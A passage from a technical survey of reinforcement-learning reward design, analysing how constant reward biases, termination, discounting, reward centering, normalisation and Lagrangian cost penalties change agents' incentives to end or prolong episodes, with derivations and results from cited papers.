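With the positive reward, agents ran every episode to the time limit. A constant negative reward, which also contains no information about the expert, was enough to solve Empty because agents could only stop accumulating negative reward by finding the goal. In GoToDoor, agents with this reward succeeded 38% of the time, somewhat above the 25% expected from an agent that opens the nearest door. DAC did no better in GoToDoor, as expected from its shared absorbing state.

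The difference between the neutral and negative rewards is less clear. With 60 test episodes per cell, 97% against 93% in GoToDoor is a difference of two or three episodes. Jena and colleagues also built their own version of DAC on PPO, whereas the original uses a different algorithm that reuses old experience, so some of DAC's poorer results may come from the adaptation.

They support the neutral reward with an argument about an ideal discriminator.

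*Derivation.* Suppose every expert action earns R, every other action earns 0, and the expert finishes in p steps. An agent could copy the first p − 1 steps and then alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. It would give up γ^(p−1)·R for the final step and gain γ^p·R/(1 − γ²) from the loop. Looping is at least as good as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², or about γ ≥ 0.618. If wrong actions earn −R instead, the loop is worth −γ^(p−1)·R/(1 + γ), which is negative, so finishing is better at every γ.

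The argument applies to an agent that can already copy the expert almost to the end. An untrained agent takes mostly wrong actions and earns about −R per step, so its expected return from continuing is negative and it does best to end the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues had described this two years earlier in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method related to GAIL that uses the formula with both positive and negative rewards. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so rewards are mostly negative and agents commonly end episodes early instead of learning to imitate.

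Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found results that fit this explanation. The experiments compared eight formulas on six simulated control tasks, using GAIL with PPO, five expert episodes and five random seeds. The table gives the returns for five of the formulas, scaled so that values near 1 mean successful imitation:

| Reward | HalfCheetah | Reacher | BipedalWalker | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d |
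|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| D | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| e^D | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.70 | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The formula hardly mattered in HalfCheetah and Reacher, which always run for a fixed number of steps in their standard versions. In the other four tasks, where a fall can end the episode, results with the same formulas ranged from complete success to complete failure. This difference is expected from the arithmetic of episode lengths.

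Changing the reward from D, which lies between 0 and 1, to e^D, which lies between 1 and 2.72, is roughly like adding a constant of at least 1 to a reward that already worked. e^D did worse than D in all four tasks where the robot could fall. Wang suspects that giving a reward of at least 1 for even the least expert-like behaviour damages early learning. The two formulas also differ in shape, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a constant.

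Wang concluded that survival incentives may be a less widespread problem than the earlier papers implied. But in these tasks the early endings were mostly falls, so an incentive to keep going helped the agent imitate the expert. The same positive formula gave the opposite result in Jena and colleagues' grids, where the agent has to finish. On BipedalWalker, the learning algorithm also mattered. The neutral reward performed poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, which learns from stored experience, and the negative reward failed with both.

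Researchers have not settled on a formula since then. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) used a language model to search for new ones, on the grounds that the formula still strongly influences how training proceeds.

### A three-state test

Most benchmark tasks favour one reward sign, so a method can score well on them for the wrong reason. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that detects this. Both tasks have the same three states. Every action in the first state leads to the second. From the second, the agent can go back to the first or move to the third, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after ten steps. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, where the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, where it should end the episode as soon as it can.

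An unbiased imitator should pass both tasks, since the demonstrations show exactly what to do. Freire and colleagues trained each algorithm with 15 random seeds for 500,000 steps, which is a lot of practice for a problem with one real decision. None of the three public implementations of GAIL passed both tasks. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. A researcher comparing GAIL with another method on a walking task would therefore get different results depending on which implementation they used.

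The tasks also exposed a problem with learning rewards from preferences, where the algorithm sees pairs of short clips, is told which clip in each pair is better, and fits a reward that explains those choices. Results ranged from random to expert level across seeds. The implementation compared clips of equal length and did not account for episodes that end early. Every step in an EarlyTerm task earns the same reward, so all the clips looked equally good and the reward network's outputs stayed close to their initial values. The random sign of those values determined whether the agent stayed in the episode or ended it.

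Preference comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward, even when they are informative. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) used pairwise preferences to fit a score to each episode, then divided that score among the steps. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves every preference unchanged, so they had to choose the sign themselves. For an aircraft-landing task, where termination usually means success, they made all rewards negative to discourage the agent from prolonging the flight. They chose positive rewards for two fixed-length tasks and describe that choice as arbitrary.

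### A pendulum that does better by falling

The imitation experiments all involve a reward that changes during training. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) studied a fixed reward. A controller had to balance a pendulum upright, and the penalty at each step was the square of the pendulum's angle plus the square of the torque. The torque was θ times the angle, so the policy had a single parameter, θ, and the researchers could plot the return of every possible policy. For each value of θ, they averaged the results over ten starting angles.

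With episodes of fixed length, the best value was about θ = −0.1, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright. There was also a false optimum near θ = 0, where the pendulum hangs down and the controller saves effort. Hämäläinen and colleagues then ended the episode whenever the angle exceeded 2 radians. This removed the false optimum, since the pendulum could no longer reach the hanging position, but created a new one at θ = 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum the way it is already leaning, which ends the episode quickly and stops the costs.

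The new optimum is only local, but it can still trap a learner because most algorithms improve a policy in small steps. If the policy starts near θ = 0.5, every small change makes it worse, so the algorithm may never reach the best policy.

Three changes each removed the false optimum: adding a termination penalty, adding a survival bonus on every non-terminal step, and replacing each squared cost x² with the reward e^(−x²), which lies between 0 and 1. Hämäläinen and colleagues favour the last as a default because it leaves no bonus or penalty to tune. However, in a related test that optimised the sequence of torques directly, progress was slower with the exponential rewards than with the plain costs, averaged over ten runs. They also plotted the landscape for a simulated humanoid and found that early termination made it smoother there too, but that test did not compare rewards of different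 sign.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows the reverse effect, in which termination itself acts as a penalty. The method improves an existing policy while an expert watches and can press an emergency stop. In one test, the researchers gave interventions zero reward, and so no explicit penalty, but still treated each stop as a termination. The agent still learned to put avoiding interventions ahead of its task, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers therefore switched to treating each stop as a truncation.

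### When a penalty is worth postponing

A negative reward gives an agent an incentive to end an episode only if ending it avoids that reward. If the penalty comes at the end of the episode or is unavoidable, an agent that discounts future rewards gets a higher return by delaying it.

*Derivation.* Suppose every step before termination pays c, and the ending pays F one step after the last of them. If the episode lasts T steps, the return is

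c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + γ^T·F = c/(1 − γ) + γ^T·(F − c/(1 − γ)).

Only the second term depends on T, and γ^T shrinks as T grows. The agent therefore gets a higher return from a longer episode if F is less than c/(1 − γ), and from a shorter one if F is greater.

In general, an agent should end an episode early if the final reward F is greater than the value of receiving the per-step reward c forever, and delay if F is smaller. If F is zero, the sign of c determines which is better, as in the experiments with GAIL. If c is zero, the agent should delay when F is negative and end early when F is positive. When both are negative, the choice depends on their sizes. At γ = 0.99, receiving −0.5 per step forever has a value of −50, so the agent should end the episode at once if F is −20 and keep it going if F is −80. Without discounting, the total reward over T steps is cT + F, and only the sign of c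 affects the timing. The rule assumes that F is the same whenever the episode ends. If different endings give different rewards, the designer has to compare them separately.

A recent experiment on an image-generating model fits the rule. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model repeatedly corrects an image until it declares the work done. In the main version, the model received a penalty of 0.5 for stopping on an incorrect image. When the researchers added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty for editing an already correct one, the model began to stop too early, and accuracy fell from 82 to 79. Of its 116 final failures, 112 were incorrect images that it had declared finished. The comparison used one seed, and the researchers did not test the two additions separately.

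Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, observed postponement in a four-legged robot. The robot had 6 seconds to reach a target between 1 and 5 metres away, and it received the task reward only during the last second, based on how close it was to the target. It also received penalties throughout the episode for torque, collisions and jerky movement, and these were larger when it walked than when it stood still. The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run, although Rudin and colleagues had hoped it would use the available time to find an economical gait.

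The robot sets off late because future penalties are discounted. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 250 steps from now counts for about 8% of an immediate one. If walking to the target straight away incurs 20 in penalties and sprinting there 250 steps later incurs 60, the sprint's discounted penalty at the start of the episode is about 4.9, much smaller than the penalty for walking. The robot reaches the target in time either way, so the task reward doesn't favor setting off earlier.

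Rudin and colleagues added a penalty of 1 for each time step in which the robot moved at less than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. They do not report how much the robot waited with and without this penalty. A reward bias would not have reduced the waiting, because every episode in which the robot stays on its feet lasts the same 6 seconds.

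## What the constant does to learning

Adding a constant to the reward can leave the best policy unchanged but still make it easier or harder to learn. The critic's estimates start out wrong, and the constant changes how far they have to move and which actions the agent tries in the meantime. If the agent can end the episode, the constant also changes how policies rank, and an experiment that compares only final scores can't separate this effect from the effect on learning.

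### A different starting value for the critic

Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate Q(s, a) for every action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. The networks that produce these estimates usually start with outputs near zero. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) argues that adding b to every reward is equivalent to leaving the rewards unchanged and starting every estimate at −b/(1 − γ).

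*Derivation.* Suppose one agent learns from the reward r with estimates Q. A second agent learns from r + b with estimates Q′, which all start b/(1 − γ) higher. After a step that doesn't end the episode, the second agent's error is

r + b + γQ′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

because b + γb/(1 − γ) equals b/(1 − γ) and cancels. Both agents therefore make the same corrections and choose the same actions. If the second agent's estimates start at zero, the first agent's must start at −b/(1 − γ), which is −50 for b = 0.5 and γ = 0.99.

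The starting value matters because the agent compares actions it has tried with actions it hasn't. When estimates start at zero, a positive bias makes the agent stick to actions it knows, and a negative one makes it explore. Suppose two actions in a never-ending task are worth 10 and 12. If an agent that always picks the highest estimate tries the first action, that action's estimate rises above zero and the agent never tries the second. A bias of −0.2 at γ = 0.99 lowers the values to −10 and −8. Trying the first action now pushes its estimate below zero, so the agent tries the second next and eventually settles on it.

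In a table of estimates, an untried action keeps its starting value. In a neural network, training on one action also changes the estimates for other actions, so the effect on exploration is less certain. Sun and colleagues assume that estimates for actions far from anything the agent has experienced stay near zero.

### Experiments with shifted rewards

Sticking to known actions is useful in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recorded experience. The agent may greatly overestimate the value of an action missing from the recordings, and it cannot try the action to correct the estimate. Sun and colleagues trained two existing offline algorithms, BCQ and CQL, on 10,000 recorded steps. A positive shift improved learning in all the tests, and a negative one hindered it. They used +8 in most tasks, but the best size varied. With CQL, +50 did better than +8 on one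 dataset for a simulated walker, while +1 did better than +8 on a Hopper dataset.

When the agent gathers its own experience, exploring more can help. In MountainCar and several small navigation tasks, subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved a deep Q-network (DQN). A standard curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states, made the same network perform worse, apparently because the bonus starts out as a positive constant on every step. The bonus helped once Sun and colleagues subtracted enough from it that it was never positive. Shifts between −1 and −2.5 worked well with the bonus, but much larger negative shifts made the agent explore so much that it learned more slowly.

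For continuous control, one method trains three critics on the same experience, with rewards shifted by −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picks one at random to guide the policy in each episode. It beat TD3, the algorithm it builds on, in all five simulated robot tasks, and beat an ensemble of three unshifted critics in most of them.

The clearest test of exploration used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. Sun and colleagues changed the reward to 1 for each step of fast forward movement and 0 otherwise. Over eight runs, subtracting 0.5 from each reward sped up learning, and adding 0.5 slowed it down. Standard HalfCheetah episodes all last equally long, so the subtraction cannot have helped by encouraging the agent to finish sooner.

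### Where the claim of an unchanged optimum holds

Sun and colleagues claim that the shift never changes the best policy. Their argument adds b/(1 − γ) to the value of every action, which is correct only if the agent receives the constant b forever. This condition holds if the task never ends, or if only a time limit interrupts it and the critic bootstraps at that limit. *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL*, the conference version of the paper, makes the same claim and adds that the shift changes how the agent learns. Neither version makes an exception for termination.

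When an episode terminates, the bias also acts as a hidden termination penalty, or as a bonus if the bias is negative. At b = −0.5 and γ = 0.99, the bonus on the last step is 49.5. In tasks that can end, a negative bias therefore acts as a higher starting value plus a termination bonus.

In Sun and colleagues' maze, the agent earns a reward only at the goal. If only the goal can end the episode, the incentive to terminate doesn't change which policy is best, as in the grid without a pit. In small mazes the negative shift did no better than occasional random actions, but in mazes of size 15 and 20 the agent learned much faster with the shift. This is consistent with the shift working mainly through exploration, since random actions soon find the goal in a small maze.

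The result for Humanoid, a simulated robot whose standard episodes end when it falls, is harder to interpret. Good agents earned about 5 per step. Subtracting 5 from every reward raised final performance by 60%, while adding 5 slowed learning and led to a worse policy. After the subtraction, a robot that would have earned less than 5 per step gets negative rewards, so it has a reason to fall and end the episode. But a gait that would have earned exactly 5 now earns zero, so a robot that can earn more has a reason to look for a better gait and stay up. The comparison cannot separate the effect of this second incentive from the effect of exploration.

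### Exploration or pressure to finish

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested positive and negative biases on a task that ends at success. The agent controls a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by random mutation and recombination. In this problem, called OneMax, the algorithm has to find a hidden string of n bits, and it learns only how many bits of each candidate are right. At every step the agent chooses a population size, and the algorithm evaluates about twice that many candidates. The reward is the improvement in the best candidate minus the number of evaluations. The episode ends when the algorithm finds the string, or at a generous cutoff.

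With this reward, a double deep Q-network (DDQN) often got stuck on a population size of 1, the cheapest choice at every step. Nguyen and colleagues then added biases of ±1, ±3 and ±5, with γ = 0.99 and ten training runs for each setting. The table gives the evaluations that the best learned policies needed, divided by n, so lower is better:

| Bias | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
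| +5 | 5.65 | 6.79 | 7.89 | 8.55 |
| +3 | 5.66 | 6.81 | 7.89 | 8.61 |
| +1 | 5.66 | 6.81 | 7.89 | 8.60 |
| 0 | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| −1 | 4.99 | 5.68 | 6.58 | 7.04 |
| −3 | 5.05 | 5.42 | 5.98 | 6.48 |
| −5 | 5.00 | 5.52 | 5.67 | 6.12 |
| Rule derived from theory | 5.48 | 5.93 | 6.24 | 6.30 |

Every negative bias beat every positive one, and −5 beat the theoretical rule at all four sizes.

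Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to exploration. With a bias of −3, the agent's policy changed much more between evaluations before it settled down. Raising the share of random actions from 20% to as much as 50% had no comparable effect. But the agent would also abandon a population size of 1 if the changed reward made it unattractive, so the extra policy changes don't prove that exploration was the cause.

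Pressure to finish could produce the same gain. Without discounting, the reward measures exactly what Nguyen and colleagues want. In a successful episode, the improvements add up to the distance from the first candidate to the hidden string. The agent cannot influence that distance, so its total reward varies only with the number of evaluations. Discounting distorts this by giving late evaluations less weight.

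*Derivation.* Ignoring the improvements, suppose a population size of 1 uses 2 evaluations per step for 150 steps, or 300 in total, and a population size of 4 uses 8 per step for 30 steps, or 240 in total. The second policy is better because it uses fewer evaluations. At γ = 0.99, however, the discounted lengths are 77.9 and 26.0, so the returns are about −156 and −208, and the first policy looks better. Adding a bias of −3 at each step changes the returns to about −389 and −286, which restores the correct order. Any bias below about −1 would do so.

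In this example, the negative bias improves the result without changing exploration, because it counteracts discounting. If this also happened in the experiment, removing the discount should work about as well as adding the bias, and it nearly did. With no bias and γ = 1, the scores at the four sizes were 4.93, 5.50, 5.86 and 6.03. The best shifting method, which sets a negative bias from the rewards in the first 10,000 steps, scored 4.92, 5.44, 5.72 and 5.99 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, adding that bias made the scores slightly worse and learning much slower. This fits the explanation too, since without discounting the bias penalises the number of steps as well as the evaluations that matter. But Nguyen and colleagues found very large gradients when they combined the bias with a high discount factor, and these may also have slowed learning.

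Some of the evidence still supports exploration as an explanation. At γ = 0.99, the shifted agent learned faster and more steadily than the unshifted agent at γ = 1, although their best policies were almost equally good. Better exploration may therefore explain part of the gain in speed, while pressure to finish could explain most of the improvement in the final policy. An experiment could separate the two by adding b/(1 − γ) instead of b on the last step, which would cancel the pressure to finish but keep the different starting value.

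### Subtracting the average reward

A constant sometimes slows learning simply because the critic has to learn it. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a loop of three states in which one move earns 3 and the other two earn nothing. The average reward is 1 per step, and at γ = 0.99 the states have values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Only the differences between these values can affect a choice of action. They are at most about 2, so a small percentage error in the common part of about 100 could hide the differences. Subtracting the average reward from every reward changes the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

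In *reward centering*, the agent estimates the average reward as it learns and subtracts the estimate from every reward. The simplest estimate is a running mean, which measures the average reward of the policy being followed. For methods that learn about one policy while following another, Naik and colleagues therefore use an estimate based on the critic's errors.

Naik and colleagues tested Q-learning on a queueing task that never ends. Jobs arrive in a queue, and the agent earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 for accepting a job, depending on its priority, and nothing for rejecting it. At γ = 0.99, Q-learning learned values of about 268 without centering and 0.42 with it. They then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all rewards. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across the five versions, even though all five have the same best policy. With centering, it learned at about the same rate in each. They got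 a similar result in Catch, a game of catching falling fruit, when they subtracted 2 from its rewards.

The problem extends beyond Q-learning. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested five common algorithms, including PPO, on larger simulated robot tasks and Atari games. All five performed poorly when every reward included a large constant, and centering the rewards removed this sensitivity.

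Centering does not carry over directly to tasks that end. Naik and colleagues describe a grid where every step earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The average reward is −1, so after centering every step earns 0, and without discounting the agent no longer gains anything by reaching the goal sooner. In 2026, De Asis and colleagues explained that this problem arises in general because the total amount subtracted depends on how many steps remain, which varies between states and actions.

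De Asis and colleagues found that centering, with their correction for the last step, can also help in episodic tasks. In a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of −1 per step, it made Q-learning considerably faster. It made little difference in the same grid with a single reward at the goal, perhaps because the values there vary less or because finding the goal was the main difficulty. Centering also improved learning in four of five small Atari-style games and two of five simulated robot tasks, and did about as well as the uncentered method in the rest. It never did clearly worse, which is unsurprising because they tuned how quickly the estimate of the average changes, and setting this speed to zero gives the uncentered method.

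### Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation

Many training programs normalise rewards automatically, and some forms of normalisation can undo a survival bonus. Suppose a walking robot receives 2 for a good step and 1 for a clumsy one, equally often. Both rewards are positive, so the robot always gains by staying up. Subtracting the running mean of 1.5 turns the rewards into 0.5 and −0.5. If the program makes no correction at termination, a robot that expects only clumsy steps from its current position again has an incentive to end the episode by falling.

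A larger bonus wouldn't help. If the designer adds b to every reward, the running mean also rises by b once it has caught up, and the subtraction removes the addition entirely:

(r + b) − (mean + b) = r − mean.

The mean also rises as the robot improves. A movement whose reward was above the mean early in training may later fall below it, so its normalised reward can change from positive to negative.

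Unlike adding a constant, dividing every reward by the same standard deviation leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because it multiplies all returns by the same positive factor. For example, rewards of 2 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5, so they become 4 and 2, which are still positive. The ranking is preserved only if the program also divides any termination penalty by that number. In a Lagrangian method, however, dividing the reward but not the cost changes the cost's weight relative to the reward.

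Scaling rewards can make training more stable, but it doesn't solve every problem with them. In the OneMax study, Nguyen and colleagues divided rewards by the standard deviation of the accumulated reward, a common technique for policy-gradient methods, and saw no noticeable improvement.

### When a time limit cuts off the bias

A survival bonus makes it more important to handle time limits correctly. If a program treats truncation as termination, the critic's target for the last step contains only that step's reward. For a robot that could have walked on indefinitely with a bonus of 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99, the target omits future bonuses with a discounted value of 49.5. If the robot cannot observe the time, the critic cannot distinguish the last step from an ordinary one, so the error also affects its estimates for the rest of the episode.

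*Derivation.* Suppose the robot walks steadily, so that all states look alike, and the simulator stops every episode after N steps. Consider only the part V of the critic's estimate that comes from the bias. On N − 1 of the N steps the target is b + γV, and on the last step it is b. The estimate settles where it equals the average target:

V = b + γ(1 − 1/N)V, so V = b/(1 − γ + γ/N).

With b = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the correct value is 50, but the critic learns 45.5 if episodes last 1,000 steps and 25.1 if they last 100. The mistake therefore weakens the survival bonus as much as a 1 in N chance of falling at every step would, where N is the episode length in steps. If the bias is negative, the mistake makes future losses look smaller than they are.

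The error also distorts the policy update. In the 1,000-step case, the critic predicts 45.5 from the bias, but its target at the time limit is 0.5, so the last action appears to have an advantage of about −45. Training then makes that action less likely, even though the robot did nothing wrong. Only robots that stay up long enough to reach the limit receive this false penalty.

Pardo and colleagues proposed fixing this by continuing to bootstrap when an episode is truncated. The target for the bias on the last step then becomes 0.5 + 0.99 × 50 = 50, and the false penalty disappears. The program has to evaluate the critic at the final state of the old episode, before the simulator replaces it with the first state of the next episode.

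Bootstrapping after a fall has a different effect, because it changes the task. Wan and colleagues did this deliberately with five simulated robots. A fall or flip brought a penalty of 10 and returned the robot to its starting position, but the rewards after the reset still counted. Since the reward never stops in this version, a constant cannot change which policy is best. The same algorithms learned policies that collected more reward in these tasks than policies trained on the ordinary episodic versions, and they did so by resetting more often. In the episodic version a falling robot loses all its future reward, while here it loses only 10 and the time it takes to get moving again. Raising the reset penalty made resets rarer and sometimes increased the total reward.

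### Baselines in policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust action probabilities directly. The simplest version makes each action the agent took more probable in proportion to the return that followed. To reduce noise, most methods first subtract a *baseline* from the return, usually the critic's estimate of V(s), which leaves an estimate of the advantage.

If every action leads to an episode of the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every return. Suppose two equally likely actions return 1 and 3, and the constant raises these to 101 and 103. Without a baseline, each update strongly raises the probability of whichever action the agent took. The constant's effects cancel on average because the probabilities must add up to 1, but in a small sample, the action the agent happens to try more often gains too much probability. Subtracting a baseline of 102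 leaves −1 and +1, the same as subtracting 2 from the original returns.

When actions affect how long the episode lasts, the baseline cannot remove the whole constant.

*Derivation.* Let L(s, a) be the expected discounted number of steps still to come after action a in state s, and L(s) its average over the policy's actions. A bias of b raises Q(s, a) by b·L(s, a) and V(s) by b·L(s). The advantage therefore changes by

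b(L(s, a) − L(s)).

This is zero for every action only if all actions have the same expected discounted length. For example, suppose a robot is equally likely to take a careful stride, which leaves 200 steps in the episode, or a lunge, which leaves 10. At γ = 0.99, the discounted lengths are 86.6 and 9.6, with an average of 48.1. A bias of 0.5 adds 43.3 to the return of the stride and 4.8 to that of the lunge. The baseline subtracts the average of about 24, but the stride still gains about 19 in advantage and the lunge loses as much. A correct baseline must leave this survival incentive in place because the stride has the higher return under the biased reward.

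The cancellation also depends on an accurate critic. At the start of training, the critic's estimates are near zero, so advantages calculated from them contain most of the constant until the critic learns it. This may be one reason PPO was also sensitive to constants in Wan and colleagues' never-ending tasks, where an exact baseline would have removed them. In preliminary tests on similar tasks, Naik and colleagues found that centering the rewards made PPO learn faster and more reliably, even though PPO already uses a baseline.

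PPO programs often normalise the advantages too, as Nguyen and colleagues did in the OneMax study, by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. Unlike subtracting the mean reward, this doesn't create a termination incentive, because the program subtracts the average only once from each action's advantage, however many steps follow. A mean subtracted from the reward counts again at every remaining step.

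## Cost penalties weighted by a Lagrange multiplier

A Lagrangian method subtracts λc from the reward at every step and changes λ throughout training. A reward bias large enough to keep the agent in the episode early in training may therefore be too small later. Choosing a very large bias in advance can also fail, because the agent may collect the bias instead of doing its task.

### How a rising λ turns rewards negative

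Suppose the robot crossing the room has a reward of −0.5 on every step and the designer adds a bias of 1, so that it receives 0.5. A step on which it touches the furniture has a cost of 1. The robot makes 15 such contacts per episode, the limit is 5, and the learning rate for λ is 0.05. Until the robot changes its behaviour, each update raises λ by 0.05 × (15 − 5) = 0.5:

| Updates | λ | Step without contact | Step with contact |
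|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

*Derivation.* Let r_min be the lowest reward and c_max the highest cost on a single step. The penalised reward with the bias is never below r_min + b − λc_max, so no step has a negative reward if

b ≥ −r_min + λc_max.

For the robot this means b ≥ 0.5 + λ, so a bias of 1 is enough only while λ ≤ 0.5. With several costs, each adds its own λc_max to the bound.

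When termination is worth zero, keeping the reward non-negative at every step removes the incentive to terminate, but a smaller bias is often enough. Suppose the robot touches a sofa for 10 steps while squeezing past it, then has 100 clear steps to the wall. Without discounting, carrying on is worth 110 × 0.5 − 10λ, which stays positive until λ exceeds 5.5. A clumsy robot that never gets past the sofa does better by falling as soon as λ exceeds 0.5. A λ between 0.5 and 5.5 can therefore lead an untrained policy to end its episodes even though a trained policy would carry on.

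*Derivation.* In state s, let V_r(s) and V_C(s) be the expected discounted reward and cost still to come, without the bias, and L(s) the expected discounted number of remaining steps. Continuing is at least as good as ending the episode at once if V_r(s) − λV_C(s) + b·L(s) ≥ 0, which means

b ≥ (λV_C(s) − V_r(s)) / L(s).

The two bounds differ most when costs are rare. In one experiment by Ding and colleagues, a four-legged robot may exceed a torque limit on at most 1 step in 20,000. If λ reached 1,000, keeping the reward non-negative at every step would require a bias of at least 1,000. But at the permitted rate, the penalty would lower the average reward by only 0.05 per step.

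### Dividing by 1 + λ

Some programs divide the penalised reward by 1 + λ, so that a large λ doesn't cause very large changes to the policy. This doesn't change the best policy at a given λ, because it scales every return by the same positive number. It also scales down a bias that the designer adds before dividing, but not one added afterwards.

*Derivation.* Without a bias, the divided reward is

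(r − λc)/(1 + λ) = [1/(1 + λ)]·r + [λ/(1 + λ)]·(−c).

This is a weighted average of r and −c, so it can't fall below the lower of r_min and −c_max. A bias b added after the division keeps the reward non-negative at every step, for any λ, if b ≥ max(−r_min, c_max). A bias added before the division contributes only b/(1 + λ), so the condition is still b ≥ −r_min + λc_max.

For a step on which the robot touches the furniture, a bias of 1 gives these rewards:

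| λ | No division | Bias added before dividing | Bias added after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −2.5 | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| 9 | −8.5 | −0.85 | 0.05 |

The rewards in the last column are never negative, but they create a stronger incentive to survive. Adding b after dividing by 1 + λ ranks policies the same way as adding (1 + λ)b before dividing. At λ = 9, a bias of 1 is therefore equivalent to a bias of 10 on the original reward, and the agent may gain more by prolonging the episode than by making progress.

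Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, giving (J − λJ_C)/(1 + λ), in both their own method and the ordinary Lagrangian baselines. Any constant in the reward function is part of J, so it shrinks as λ grows. A designer could keep the constant at b after the division by adding (1 + λ)b to each reward. But Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change quickly, and this addition would make the reward critic's targets depend on λ.

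Other programs subtract the weighted cost without dividing the result. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) includes a Lagrangian version of TD3 as a baseline, in which the policy maximises the reward critic's estimate minus λ times the cost critic's. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) subtracts λ times the cost directly from each reward and keeps λ at 2. In both cases, a constant in the reward keeps its full size, and the bound on b rises with λ.

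Normalisation can have an effect similar to division. Ding and colleagues normalise the reward and cost advantages separately before combining them. In the earlier example of a stride and a lunge, a bias of 0.5 alone created advantages of about +19 and −19. If a fast stride is better than a slow one by 2, dividing by a standard deviation near 19 reduces that difference to about 0.1. The cost advantages are divided by their own standard deviation, so they don't shrink in the same way. A large survival bonus can therefore make cost count for more relative to progress, even if λ stays the same.

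Stooke and colleagues also propose an optional factor that multiplies the cost's part of the update by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's size. With this factor, training went almost identically when they multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. They didn't test adding a constant. A constant that creates a strong survival incentive would enlarge the reward gradient, and the factor would then increase the weight on cost in proportion.

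### How heavily a method can weigh the cost

To choose a constant that keeps rewards positive throughout training, a designer needs an upper limit on the weight given to cost, but an ordinary Lagrange multiplier λ has none. Newer methods also weight the cost in other ways, so the penalty may be larger than λ alone would make it.

Ding and colleagues subtract a quadratic term, (β/2)(J_C − d)², whenever the total cost exceeds its limit.

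*Derivation.* A small increase in J_C then lowers the objective by λ + β(J_C − d) per unit, which is the effective weight on cost. The bound on the bias becomes

b ≥ −r_min + [λ + β(J_C − d)]·c_max.

By default, Ding and colleagues set β equal to the learning rate for λ. The effective weight is the value λ would have after one more basic update, so the quadratic term changes the required bias only slightly. The four-legged robot still met its limits when they multiplied this β by factors up to 20. It violated some limits with larger factors, possibly because the penalty dominated the updates and amplified noise.

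Penalised PPO (P3O), one of their baselines, applies a fixed weight while the agent is over the limit and none while it is under. Ding and colleagues point out that such a weight must be very large to guarantee the same solution as the constrained problem. A bias large enough to offset the penalty above the limit would then be far too large below it, where no penalty is subtracted.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a barrier that starts to penalise cost before it reaches the limit. The slope of the barrier acts as a multiplier. When the total cost is below the limit by a margin m, the slope is 1/(τm), capped at τ, a constant that the designer chooses. With τ = 10, the slope is 0.1 at a margin of 1 and 1 at a margin of 0.1. It reaches 10 at a margin of 0.01 and stays there as the cost rises further, including when it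 is over the limit.

This cap makes it possible to choose one bias for the whole of training, although the bias may be much larger than τ suggests.

*Derivation.* Yang and colleagues measure reward by its average advantage per step, but they measure cost by its discounted total, in which the average cost advantage is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). The weight of a unit of cost against a unit of reward is therefore at most τ/(1 − γ). A bias keeps every step non-negative throughout training if

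b ≥ −r_min + τc_max/(1 − γ).

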